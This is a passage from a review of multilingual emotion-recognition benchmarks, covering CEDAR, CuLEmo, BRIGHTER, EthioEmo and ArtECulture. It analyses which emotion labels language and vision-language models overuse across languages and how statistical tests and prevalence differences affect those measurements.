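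With counts this small, a model that used a label equally often in every language would still have very different ratios across languages. Ten "surprise" answers per language would give a ratio of 1.67 in Arabic and 0.56 in Swahili, where 18 pictures have that gold label. The no-preference baseline has the same problem, since at a = 0.3 it is 3.6 for "surprise" in Arabic and 1.4 in Swahili. So at least part of Aya-Vision-8B's surplus of "surprise" in Arabic probably comes from dividing by a small gold-label count.

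Pooling all seven languages gives larger counts, with 90 picture items that have surprise as their gold label. But pooling can hide real differences between languages, as JWGFVR warns about forecasts from different regions. The model with ten "surprise" answers per language would have a pooled ratio of 0.78, which doesn't match its ratio in either Arabic or Swahili.

The usual remedy is a confidence interval, a range that shows how much the ratio might change with another sample of scenes. The six Arabic gold labels for "surprise" are consistent with an expected count of about 2 to 13 in 400 such scenes. If a model answered "surprise" 30 times, its ratio would be 5, but the interval would run from about 2.3 to 14, even if the 30 were treated as fixed. Contentment is the gold label for 119 Arabic pictures. If a model gave that answer 90 times, its ratio would be 0.76, with a narrower interval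 of 0.66 to 0.89.

Researchers often get such intervals by bootstrapping. They draw 400 items at random from the 400 in the test, allowing repeats, recalculate the ratio, and do this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Each draw must keep the model's answer and the gold label for an item together, because they are not independent. To compare two languages, each draw should also keep the two language versions of a scene together. If six scenes have surprise as their gold label, two or three draws in a thousand will contain none of them, which leaves the ratio undefined. Dai and colleagues publish their ratios without intervals.

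A related question is whether a ratio differs from 1 by more than chance would explain. Since the model and the annotators label the same items, the right tool is a test of marginal homogeneity, which checks whether two sets of labels for the same items have the same totals. For a single label, this is McNemar's test. Let b be the number of items on which only the model chose the label, and c the number on which only the annotators did. Items on which they agree add equally to both totals, so they drop out. If the totals differ only by chance, b and c should be about equal, and the statistic

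(b − c)² / (b + c)

follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. When b + c is below about 25, an exact calculation, like the one for coin tosses, is safer.

Suppose a model answers "surprise" to 13 Arabic pictures, is right about three of them, and misses three others that should have had that label. Its ratio is 13/6, or 2.17, with b = 10 wrong answers and c = 3 misses. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time, so the surplus could easily be chance. Now suppose the model answers "contentment" to 90 Arabic pictures, is right about 60, and misses 59 others. The ratio of 0.76 is much closer to 1, but a split at least as uneven as b = 30 to c = 59 would happen by chance only about twice in a thousand tests.

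The Stuart–Maxwell test extends the idea to all labels at once. Testing each label separately in seven languages would take 98 tests per model for fourteen labels, and about five of those would give p-values below the usual 5% threshold even if the model had no skew. But none of these tests separates a preference from ordinary guessing, because the totals of a model that guesses evenly among the labels also differ from the annotators'. Separating the two requires simulating such guessing many times and checking whether the model's count falls outside the simulated range.

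### Adding labels up into quadrants

Grouping the labels also makes the counts larger. For each quarter q of the valence-arousal plane, Dai and colleagues calculate

quadrant bias = [N(predicted in q) − N(gold in q)] / N(all items) × 100%

They calculate the bias for all languages together and for each language separately. If 30% of a model's answers fall in a quarter that holds 20% of the gold labels, the bias for that quarter is +10 percentage points. The biases for the four quarters add up to zero when every answer is a label from the list.

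Because this measure is a difference rather than a ratio, it gives more weight to common labels. In the picture set, a ratio of 2 for "surprise" would add about 13 answers in 400, or 3 points, while a ratio of 0.6 for "contentment" would remove about 45, or 11 points. Surprise has the more extreme ratio, but the shortfall in contentment affects more than three times as many pictures.

Quadrant bias also doesn't count confusions between emotions in the same quadrant. Happiness, amusement and surprise are all classed as pleasant and high-arousal, so a model that answered "surprise" to every happy scene would have a quadrant bias of zero.

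The even guesser's bias in a quarter is (1 − a) times the difference between that quarter's share of the label list and its share of the gold labels. Anger, disgust, fear and pain are four of the 14 labels (29%) but account for only 14% of the gold labels for CEDAR's text scenes. Any model that guesses a lot will therefore appear biased toward unpleasant, excited emotions.

Dai and colleagues report that on text, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 leans towards the unpleasant, excited quarter by 10.6 points and the European model Mistral Small 3.2 by 16.8, while OpenAI's GPT-4o leans towards pleasant, excited emotions by 14.2. An even guesser as accurate as Claude would lean towards the unpleasant, excited quarter by about 9 points, and one as accurate as Mistral by about 11. Even guessing could therefore account for most of Claude's leaning at the level of the whole quarter, but Claude still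 answers "anger" 2.8 times as often as the annotators, compared with about 1.5 times for the even guesser. Even guessing explains little of GPT-4o's leaning, since an even guesser of its accuracy would lean towards pleasant, excited emotions by only about 1 point.

### Gaps in performance between languages

The measures so far compare counts of labels. *What Aggregate Accuracy Hides*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces two that compare model performance. The Cultural Inequity Score measures how concentrated a model's disparities between languages are. The Emotion-Stratified Gap measures how much performance on a single emotion differs between cultures.

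The paper applies both measures to four models on CEDAR in six languages. A model designed for many languages was more even than a larger general-purpose model, with a lower Cultural Inequity Score, but less accurate overall. The paper also reports that models with similarly low accuracy in Swahili can make quite different errors. For example, one might label nearly everything "happiness", while another spreads its errors across all the labels.

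Happiness had the largest Emotion-Stratified Gap in all four models, despite relatively high average accuracy. This fits the picture ratios, where every model overuses "happiness". A model that overuses the label will be right in many happy scenes, but its "happiness" answers will be wrong more often in languages where people choose the label less. The number of CEDAR text scenes with happiness as the gold label ranges from 55 in Spanish to 212 in Swahili. The gap alone doesn't establish this explanation, because it can come from too many "happiness" answers in one language or too few in another.

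### Comparing models with the full spread of human votes

All these measures use majority labels and so ignore minority votes. Dai and colleagues partly corrected for this by also accepting the second most common human label for the text scenes. They rescored four models with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results across labels. The differences between languages remained. GPT-4o, for example, scored 0.76 in English and 0.61 in Swahili.

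Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) went further in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* by keeping every vote. They took 2,000 English Reddit comments, each with labels from three to five people who chose among 27 emotions and "neutral". For each comment, they calculated the share of human votes each label received. They then asked each of four models for a label 40 times, at four temperature settings, and calculated the share of answers each label received.

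Their main measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p holds the human shares, q the model's shares and m the average of the two, it is

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p·log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q·log₂(q/m)

where each sum runs over all labels. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if people and the model have no label in common. If three annotators in five chose amusement and two chose annoyance, a model that always answered "amusement" would match the majority label, but its divergence from the annotators would be 0.24.

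The four models averaged between 0.45 and 0.59. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model trained on labelled comments from the same collection, averaged 0.30. Even on comments where all annotators chose the same emotion, the four models averaged between 0.31 and 0.56, while RoBERTa averaged 0.10, so human disagreement is not the only reason for the high scores.

Inoshita and colleagues also checked whether the models' answers varied more on comments that divided people. They measured this variety with Shannon entropy, which is 0 when all the labels match and grows as the labels spread out. Human and model entropies correlated at only 0.20 to 0.24 for the four models, and at 0.47 for RoBERTa. The researchers caution that people disagree because they perceive things differently, whereas the variety in one model's repeated answers depends partly on the temperature setting.

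The researchers also subtracted the average human share for each label from the model's share, because a divergence doesn't show whether a model gives a label too often or too rarely. Three of the four models gave "disapproval" too often, by 16 to 27 percentage points, and "neutral" too rarely, by 12 to 14 points. The fourth, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, gave "neutral" 16 points too often. The human shares count minority votes in full, so this comparison avoids the distortion that majority voting causes.

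Inoshita and colleagues advise caution about labels with fewer than 50 examples. Among CEDAR's pictures, only happiness and contentment have at least 50 gold labels in every language, and the other twelve labels have fewer than 50 in every language. The study by Inoshita and colleagues partly avoids this problem with a larger sample, but it covers only English, so it cannot show whether the gap between models and people changes with the language.

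## Which emotions do language models assign too often or too rarely in different languages?

When labeling text, language models choose "embarrassment" less often than people do, and most of them choose "amusement", "anger" and "happiness" more often. The gap for "embarrassment" seems to be largest in Japanese. Nearly all of this evidence comes from CEDAR's text scenes, because most other multilingual tests report accuracy but not how often models use each label.

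### Embarrassment, anger and amusement in CEDAR

All 17 models that Dai and colleagues tested on text chose "embarrassment" less often than people did. Their prediction ratios for it (the model's count for a label divided by the human count) range from 0.29 for Aya-101, an older multilingual model, to 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a median of 0.52. Sixteen models overused "amusement" and fifteen overused "anger". Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest ratio for anger, 4.96. It chose anger for about one scene in five, while people chose it for one in 25.

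Guessing explains some of this, because it lowers the ratio of a common label such as embarrassment and raises that of a rare one such as anger. A model that had the 17 models' average accuracy of 39% and otherwise guessed evenly among the labels would have a ratio of 0.61 for embarrassment and 1.55 for anger. Twelve models have a lower ratio than this for embarrassment, and nine have a higher one for anger. For amusement, twelve models exceed the 1.73 expected from guessing. All 17 exceed the 0.77 expected for happiness, although three of them still use that label less than people do.

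The table gives the ratios for six models. The last column, calculated from the published ratios and label counts, shows the smallest share of answers each model would have to change for its label totals to match people's.

| Model | Accuracy | anger | happiness | amusement | contentment | embarrassment | Answers to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 45% | 1.54 | 1.08 | 2.24 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 10% |
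| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 1.43 | 0.93 | 3.01 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 2.80 | 1.53 | 1.07 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 0.98 | 1.85 | 2.26 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 19% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31% | 4.96 | 2.12 | 2.19 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 35% |
| Aya-101 | 31% | 4.19 | 2.79 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 40% |
| *Even guesser* | 39% | 1.55 | 0.77 | 1.73 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 22% |

Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has the least skewed totals of the 17 models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash is the most accurate. These totals combine all the languages a model supports, which can hide differences between languages.

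GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have similar accuracy, and both replace calm emotions such as contentment and relief with excited ones. They differ mainly in which excited emotions they choose. GPT-4o assigns pleasant, excited emotions 14.2 points too often, mainly "happiness" (about nine points) and "amusement" (about four). Claude assigns unpleasant, excited emotions 10.6 points too often, mostly anger (about seven) and fear (about three). Claude also assigns pleasant, excited emotions about five points too often, and it overuses "happiness" by half.

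InternVL3.5-38B, an open Chinese model, underuses "embarrassment" like every other model, giving that answer 0.56 times as often as people do. It looks like an exception because it answers "sadness" 2.89 times as often as people do. Embarrassment and sadness are the only emotions in the unpleasant, calm quarter, so the extra "sadness" answers leave the model leaning 3.3 points towards that quarter overall.

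### How much of the Japanese gap is prevalence?

In Japanese, most models assign unpleasant, calm emotions too rarely, by about 20 points. Dai and colleagues found this pattern in no other language and call it a failure specific to Japanese. However, embarrassment is the gold label for 326 of 1,166 scenes in Japanese, compared with 166 in English, so a model that assigns embarrassment too rarely in both languages would fall further short in Japanese.

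Suppose a model uses "embarrassment" exactly half as often as people do in every language, a ratio of 0.5, and gets everything else right:

Japanese: 0.5 × 326 = 163 missing answers, and 163 / 1,166 = 14.0 points

English: 0.5 × 166 = 83 missing answers, and 83 / 1,166 = 7.1 points

This model looks twice as biased in Japanese even though it treats the two languages alike. Differences in prevalence therefore explain part of the apparent effect of language.

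The models use the labels embarrassment and sadness less often in Japanese than in English, although Japanese speakers use them much more often than English speakers do. Together, the two emotions are the gold label for 34% of the Japanese scenes and 20% of the English ones. In English, the models cluster around a bias of zero, so they must give these labels to about 20% of scenes. The same rate in Japanese would leave them 14 points short, but they fall about 20 points short, so they must give the labels to only about 14% of the Japanese scenes.

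Guessing doesn't explain the remaining six points, because an even guesser with the models' average accuracy in Japanese (33%) would also fall only about 14 points short. The six points are a rough estimate, since the 20 and the zero are approximate centres of results that vary between models. Japanese users miss out on the label whatever the cause, but most of the gap can be explained by the models not adapting to how often Japanese speakers choose embarrassment, without any cause specific to Japanese.

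The models' quadrant biases are similar in English but differ widely in Arabic and Swahili, which Dai and colleagues attribute to the models' limited cultural and linguistic knowledge. Some models barely seem to understand the scenes in Swahili. GPT-4o matched 50% of the Swahili labels, while MiniCPM-V-4.5 matched 7.6%, close to the 7.1% expected from picking at random among 14 labels. A model that can't understand a scene falls back on the labels it tends to choose anyway, which differ from model to model.

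Arabic doesn't fit this explanation as well. Accuracy varied slightly less across models in Arabic (20% to 51%) than in English (23% to 62%), but the models' label totals differed much more. Differences in accuracy therefore don't reliably predict differences in skew.

### Accuracy in six countries

CuLEmo has 400 questions about how "you" would feel in situations that range from table manners and dress to religion and sexual relationships. The possible answers are joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and neutral. Anger got the most votes on 30% of the questions in Ethiopia and 22% in the Emirates and Mexico.

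Belay and colleagues ran 11 models on the questions and told them which country they lived in. These are the results with English prompts:

| Country | Average accuracy | GPT-4 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 56% | 60% | 65% (Ministral-8B) |
| Mexico | 54% | 64% | 64% (GPT-4) |
| United Arab Emirates | 49% | 55% | 61% (Ministral-8B) |
| Germany | 47% | 51% | 68% (Aya-101) |
| Ethiopia | 46% | 54% | 54% (GPT-4) |
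| India | 37% | 40% | 41% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) |

Belay and colleagues conclude that models know American and Mexican norms better than Indian or Ethiopian ones. The results may well support that, but they are differences in accuracy, and Belay and colleagues don't report how often the models gave each answer.

For Germany, one can still calculate a minimum skew, because the gold label was neutral for 348 of the 400 questions (87%). GPT-4 answered 204 (51%) correctly. It would have used "neutral" most often if all 204 correct answers were "neutral" and it also gave that answer to all 52 questions for which German annotators chose an emotion. That would make 256 neutral answers, or 0.74 times the annotators' 348. GPT-4 must therefore have named an emotion at least 144 times, or about 2.8 times as often as the German annotators. The annotators' many neutral answers may reflect this particular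 group more than Germans in general.

GPT-4 seems to make a different mistake for India, often correctly predicting that a respondent would feel bad but choosing the wrong emotion out of anger, fear, sadness and guilt. In a second task, where the models chose only between positive, negative and neutral, its accuracy with Hindi prompts rose from 40% to 62%. Joy is the only pleasant emotion on CuLEmo's list, so confusion between pleasant emotions can't explain the gain. For Germany, the simpler task didn't help (48% with English prompts, against 51% before), which is consistent with a model naming an emotion where people report none.

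### Thirty languages and several labels per text

The tests that cover the most languages allow each text to have more than one emotion label. In BRIGHTER, Muhammad and colleagues asked models about one emotion at a time, such as whether a text contains anger.

The number of emotions per text varies widely by language. In the English test set, 49% of texts have two or more emotions and 10% have none, compared with 4% and 50% in Swahili. The average is therefore at least 1.4 emotions per text in English and a little over 0.5 in Swahili. A model that assigned exactly one emotion to every text would assign too few in English and nearly twice as many as it should in Swahili.

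Muhammad and colleagues gave five models eight worked examples per emotion and scored their labels with macro F1. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had the highest average, 0.50, but its scores ranged from 0.20 in Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, to 0.80 in Hindi. Most of the Hindi data consisted of emotional sentences that annotators had made up on set topics. No model scored above 0.27 in Yoruba.

A competition built on these data shows how much training can help. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) reports that the competition added Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya and drew more than 700 participants. The table compares the best of the five models in BRIGHTER with the best competition systems. Some systems could learn from labelled examples in the language being tested, and others only from examples in other languages.

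| Language | Best of five models | Trained on the language | Trained on other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| English | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Hausa | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Yoruba | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Swahili | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Emakhuwa | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Low scores in African languages don't have a single cause. In Hausa, most of the improvement came without any Hausa examples, so the original models probably understood the language reasonably well but applied the emotion labels differently from the annotators. In Emakhuwa, examples from other languages hardly helped, which suggests that the model can't understand the text. Swahili scores barely improved in either case.

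These F1 scores don't show whether a model assigns an emotion too often or too rarely, because F1 stays the same when recall and precision swap values. Belay, Azime and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on this in *Evaluating the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Multi-label Emotion Understanding*, which introduced EthioEmo, a set of news headlines and social-media posts in four Ethiopian languages (Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya). They observed that chatbot-style models such as GPT-4o-mini assigned too many emotions per text, when most texts had only one. Other kinds of model sometimes returned no emotion. The paper gives no counts, so it is unclear how large the surplus was or whether it differed between emotions.

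In the EthioEmo study, GPT-4o-mini's F1, weighted by how common each emotion is, was 0.71 in English, 0.54 in Amharic and 0.35 in Tigrinya. Machine-translating the Tigrinya texts into English raised the score to 0.48, so part of the problem was that the model read Tigrinya poorly. Translation made little difference for the Somali texts. Small models trained on the labelled examples did better than GPT-4o-mini in all four languages, scoring 0.70 in Amharic and 0.62 in Tigrinya.

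EthioEmo's gold labels also lean towards anger and disgust, which Belay and colleagues attribute partly to the conflicts of 2023 in Ethiopia and abroad. The same model would therefore have had different ratios on texts from a calmer year.

### What people choose in 15 African languages

The mix of human emotion labels can vary widely between languages. *Exploring Cultural Nuances in Emotion Perception Across 15 African Languages* (Ahmad, Dudy and colleagues, 2025) compared the human labels in existing data sets, including BRIGHTER, but did not test any models. Unpleasant emotions make up 55% of the labels in Nigerian Pidgin and 9% in isiXhosa.

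The contrast between isiXhosa and isiZulu surprised the researchers, because the two languages are very similar and the texts came from the same source. Pleasant emotions make up 66% of the isiXhosa labels and 15% of the isiZulu ones, while 72% of the isiZulu labels are neutral. A model that gave pleasant labels to 40% of texts in both languages would have a ratio of 0.6 in isiXhosa and 2.6 in isiZulu.

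Ahmad and colleagues suggest dialect or social differences as possible explanations. Different annotators are at least as plausible an explanation, since only three people labelled the texts in each of these two languages. The figures also depend on counting surprise as pleasant, although in the same data it occurs with sadness about twice as often as with joy (2,380 times versus 1,214).

Mozambican Portuguese and Emakhuwa, by contrast, have almost identical shares of pleasant, unpleasant and neutral labels. Muhammad and colleagues had the Emakhuwa texts translated from the Portuguese ones and seem to have reused the Portuguese labels. The similarity is therefore not evidence that speakers of the two languages feel alike, and a model's Emakhuwa labels would be compared with labels chosen by readers of the Portuguese texts.

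### Tests from 2026

Newer models still have large gaps between languages, but they don't always do best in English. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, 480 items in both Chinese and English. All nine recognised emotions better in Chinese. For openly expressed emotions, GPT-5 scored 67% in Chinese and 60% in English. For hidden ones, it scored 58% in Chinese and 32% in English. In CEDAR, nearly every model did better in English than in Chinese, so the language models do better in depends on the test. Lv and colleagues work in Shanghai and Beijing, and their scenes may make more sense in Chinese.

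Lv and colleagues also found that, across models and in both languages, models tended to mistake restrained resistance for passive hurt, though they don't give counts. In one scene, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without saying what is wrong with it, and the colleague replies by asking for specific suggestions. The correct label was aversion or dissatisfaction, but most models answered "grievance". This error is almost the reverse of the surplus of anger labels in CEDAR. Perhaps models choose "anger" too often for a described situation and too rarely for a polite reply, but nobody seems to have tested the two on the same scenes.

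*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, November 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, a small Qwen model and three "decision models" on ten data sets of social-media texts in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. Decision models return a probability for each answer on a closed list instead of writing text. Without any training on the task, GPT-6 Luna and the two best decision models scored on average within about 0.01 macro F1 of smaller models trained on each data set, though the researchers can't rule out a gap of 0.05. On single data sets, either approach scored higher by as much as 0.22.

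This result is encouraging about accuracy in five European languages, but it provides little evidence about the skews in CEDAR because the only labels were joy, sadness, anger and fear. A model can't underuse "embarrassment" or overuse "amusement" if neither is on the list. Piccolo and colleagues also removed every text with more than one of the four emotions, so the surplus of labels per text found in EthioEmo couldn't appear either.

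The most recent models with published prediction ratios on text, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. None of these studies tests Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so it is unknown whether they still assign "embarrassment" too rarely in Japanese. Piccolo and colleagues released every system's prediction for every text, including GPT-6 Luna's, so anyone could count that model's labels and calculate its ratios, at least for those four emotions.

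## What changes when the model is shown an image?

Models usually label emotions less accurately when part of a scene is in a picture, and they don't always overuse the same emotions as they do on text. A model's skew toward certain emotions is also easier to misjudge on pictures, because people use a different mix of labels for pictures than for text. In tests on race, words about a person changed the emotion label more than a photograph of the person did.

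### Three kinds of picture

CEDAR pairs a written situation with a picture that completes it. In one item, "you" have moved to a new city and are meeting people through mutual connections, and the question is how you feel after the initial greeting. Only the picture shows the greeting. Arabic, Hindi and Swahili speakers settled on happiness, while Chinese and Japanese speakers settled on embarrassment. A model can get this wrong by misreading the picture or by not knowing how people react to such a greeting.

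An artwork usually comes without a story, and its emotion label describes what the viewer feels. Viewers' reactions alone determine whether the gold label for a painting of misty cliffs is "awe" or "contentment", so the label depends entirely on who the viewers are.

When the image is a face, the model is asked to label the emotion of the person shown. Many face tests use photographs of actors posing a given emotion and count that emotion as correct, whatever emotion viewers see. These tests can't show whether a model agrees more with viewers from one country than with viewers from another.

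### Everyday scenes in CEDAR

Dai and colleagues' averages show that 12 of the 15 models tested on both pictures and text were less accurate on pictures, though the paper describes the drop as consistent across models. Average accuracy was 35% on pictures and 39% on text. GPT-4o lost the most, falling from 47% on text to 36% on pictures, while Mistral Small 3.2 rose from 31% to 39%.

These averages overstate how well the models do on pictures. Contentment is the gold label for 28% of the pictures, so a model that always answered "contentment" would score 28%, slightly above MiniCPM-V-4.5's 27%. On text, the same strategy would score only 18%, well below every model.

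A newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, does no better. When Chen, Song and colleagues ran it on CEDAR's pictures, it matched 45% of the English labels, 28% of the Arabic and 14% of the Chinese (55 of 400). The gold label was contentment for 107 of the Chinese pictures, so the model must have missed at least 52 of those.

Dai and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on picture items to the difficulty of interpreting symbolic pictures. But these items use different scenes from the text items, and the researchers kept a picture only if GPT-4.5 changed its answer when the picture was removed. This excluded pictures that merely illustrated the text, but it also excluded scenes whose emotion was obvious with or without the picture, so the remaining scenes may simply be harder.

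Pictures seem to help the models that are worst at reading Swahili, perhaps because a picture needs no translation. MiniCPM-V-4.5 scored 8% on Swahili text and 19% on Swahili pictures, and Qwen3-Omni-Flash rose from 10% to 25%. Some of the gain may also come from lucky guesses, since happiness and contentment are the gold labels for 42% of the pictures but only 31% of the text scenes.

### Which labels do models overuse on pictures?

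The table compares how often people and models chose six labels. The model figures are for the median of the 15 models, calculated from the published ratios and label counts.

| Label | People, text | Models, text | People, pictures | Models, pictures | Ratio, text | Ratio, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| surprise | 5% | 6% | 3% | 7% | 1.07 | 2.15 |
| amusement | 3% | 8% | 4% | 10% | 2.44 | 2.33 |
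| anger | 4% | 6% | 2% | 3% | 1.63 | 1.53 |
| happiness | 11% | 15% | 16% | 21% | 1.37 | 1.32 |
| contentment | 18% | 13% | 28% | 16% | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| embarrassment | 18% | 9% | 10% | 6% | 0.52 | 0.57 |

All 15 models have a higher prediction ratio for "surprise" on pictures than on text, and the median ratio doubles, mainly because people chose "surprise" less often for the pictures. Most models used the label only slightly more often on pictures, but MiniCPM-V-4.5 used it for about 5% of the text scenes and about 15% of the pictures.

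Models choose "contentment" slightly more often for pictures than for text, but people's use of the label increases much more. As a result, models choose it about 12 percentage points less often than people do for pictures, compared with about 6 points less often for text.

The largest surpluses of "anger" labels are much smaller on pictures than on text. Mistral Small 3.2 answered "anger" for about 19% of the text scenes but only 3% of the pictures, which probably helps explain why it was more accurate on pictures. InternVL3.5-38B and Pixtral-12B changed in the same way. The excess of "anger" on text therefore depends on the scenes, on how researchers present them, or on both, and is not a fixed trait of these models.

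The large shortfall in unpleasant, calm emotions that Dai and colleagues found in Japanese appeared only on text, but the pictures could not have shown a gap that large. Embarrassment and sadness together are the gold label for just 62 of the 400 Japanese pictures, so even a model that never used either word would fall only 15.5 points short, compared with the 20-point gap on text. The result therefore doesn't show that pictures remove the shortfall.

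### Aya-Vision-8B and "surprise" in Arabic

Dai and colleagues found Aya-Vision-8B's surplus of "surprise" only in Arabic, and they show it in a chart without giving a number. The published ratio of 5.16 covers all six languages the model supports.

Across those six languages, surprise is the gold label for 72 picture items, so a ratio of 5.16 means about 370 "surprise" answers, an average of 62 per language. If every language had that many, the ratio would be about 10 in Arabic, where only six pictures have that gold label, and 3.6 in Chinese, where 17 do.

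The surplus of "surprise" answers can't be confined to Arabic. The model labeled roughly 125 of the 400 Arabic pictures correctly, and at most six of those correct labels were "surprise". It therefore chose other labels at least 119 times, so at most 281 of its Arabic answers were "surprise". That leaves at least 90 or so in the other five languages, which have 66 gold "surprise" labels. On text, too, Aya-Vision-8B has the highest ratio for "surprise" of the 17 models, at 2.15.

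This is good evidence that Aya-Vision-8B overuses "surprise" in general, but weak evidence that Arabic causes it. The number of "surprise" answers in each language would be more informative than the ratios.

### Artworks

The first large collections of emotion labels for art across languages tested whether models could write a caption to fit a given emotion, not whether they could predict the emotion. ArtELingo, published by Youssef Mohamed and colleagues in 2022, added labels and captions in other languages, including Arabic and Chinese, to an English collection about paintings from the online gallery WikiArt. ArtELingo-28 extended the work to 28 languages in 2024.

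Chen and colleagues saw two problems with using ArtELingo to test emotion labels. Only 43% of its images had a majority emotion among English speakers, and only 40% among Arabic speakers. About 80% of the images were Western art. To build ArtECulture, the researchers kept the 4,928 images for which English, Chinese and Arabic speakers each had a majority emotion, then added 1,864 newly labeled Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Indian and Islamic works. The resulting set of 6,792 artworks is 56% Western. The labels are eight emotions and "other".

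People disagree a lot about these artworks, even within one language. Krippendorff's alpha is 0.31 for English and Arabic and 0.32 for Chinese. Agreement between the three groups' majority labels is lower, at 0.09 on a similar scale. The three groups chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the artworks and three different emotions for 20.3%.

For the remaining 66%, two groups agreed and the third did not, so any two groups gave the same label to an average of 36% of the artworks, compared with about 29% expected by chance. Majority labels are less noisy than individual votes, so if the groups reacted alike, their majority labels should agree more often than individuals within a group do, but they agree much less often. This supports the researchers' view that the groups really differ, although a label may also mean slightly different things in each language.

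Chen and colleagues tested 16 models, giving each prompt in the language of the culture concerned. None reached 50% overall. The last row of the table shows the average share of annotators' votes that went to the winning label, which roughly estimates how well a typical native speaker would do. This estimate is slightly too high because those same votes decided the label.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Overall |
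|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.2% | 50.8% | 39.6% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.3% | 45.4% | 41.5% | 48.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.2% | 51.3% | 33.0% | 47.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 56.3% | 54.3% | 30.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 41.8% | 32.0% | 44.1% |
| Pixtral-12B | 52.7% | 17.1% | 27.7% | 32.5% |
| *Annotators' votes* | 70.8% | 76.3% | 70.1% | |

Every model did best on English, and all but Pixtral-12B did worst on Arabic. Size and cost made little difference in English, where the 16 scores were within nine points of each other. In Chinese, scores ranged from 17% to 54%, and the small InternVL3.5-8B beat every larger model.

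Arabic speakers agreed with each other almost exactly as much as English speakers did, so noisy labels can't explain the gap between English and Arabic. The language of the prompt might explain some of the gap, but a separate test of one model suggests it can't explain all of it.

The Arabic scores are low enough that many models may hardly be adapting to Arabic viewers. For a typical pair of groups, a model that perfectly predicted one group's labels and gave the same answers for the other would match about 36% of the second group's labels. Half of the 16 models scored below 36% in Arabic.

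Chen and colleagues say their results reveal "English-centric affective priors", meaning that the models expect the emotional reactions common among English speakers. The accuracy scores fit that explanation, but they don't show which labels the models overuse. The main paper gives three examples of the models' answers but no counts. Qwen3.6-27B interpreted a guillotine as dark humour, misty cliffs as mysterious grandeur and a praying figure as fear of death.

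Even full counts would allow tests of only some of the patterns found in CEDAR, because ArtECulture's list of emotions includes amusement and contentment but not surprise, happiness or embarrassment.

### Posed and natural faces

Vision-language models can do well on clear photographs of posed expressions. EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?* summarises a test on NimStim, a standard set of such photographs. GPT-4o scored 86%, Gemini 2.0 Experimental 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74%, with no difference by the actors' race. The models mislabelled fear as "surprise" in 36–52% of cases. On a test with equal numbers of fearful and surprised faces, this error alone could give "surprise" a ratio of about 1.4 to 1.5.

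East Asian observers in Jack's experiments also confused fear with surprise, so a model that does the same might match East Asian viewers better than its score suggests. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* reports that people in East Asian cultures often recognise fear, surprise, anger and disgust much less accurately than Westerners. A model that scores high on posed faces may therefore agree more with Western viewers than with East Asian ones.

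Scores also depend heavily on the photographs. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on several collections of face images. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored over 60%, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored below 25%, mostly because they couldn't extract enough information from blurry images. GPT-4o's failures there may have little to do with emotion. Accuracy also varied by emotion, which the paper attributed to how often each emotion appears in the training data.

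Other tests show only the eyes and ask what the person is thinking or feeling. *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2026) found that GPT-4o's errors were highly consistent from one trial to the next. Such errors can skew the label totals. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI, describes a test with the eyes of White, Black and Korean people, in which GPT-4o scored above the human average and performed consistently across the groups.

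A model that does equally well on faces from different groups may still not match how viewers in different countries read those faces. To measure that, researchers would need separate labels from viewers in each country. They would also need large panels, because people disagree about faces even within a single university. For *Chehre* (Azari, Stanley and colleagues, 2026), 1,242 participants from a North American university labelled 2,111 videos of synthetic faces that copied people acting out emojis. About 30 people judged each video, and their agreement was as low as for the artworks (alpha = 0.31).

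### Race and skin tone

Race, skin tone and culture are easy to confuse in work on faces. *Visual processing and emotion perception from ingroup and outgroup facial expressions* points out that research on emotion across cultures usually defines cultural background by race or ethnicity. But culture and race call for different standards when judging a model's labels. Japanese and Swahili speakers report different emotions about the same scene, so a model should sometimes give them different labels. Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias*, argue that race should not change the label unless race matters to the event.

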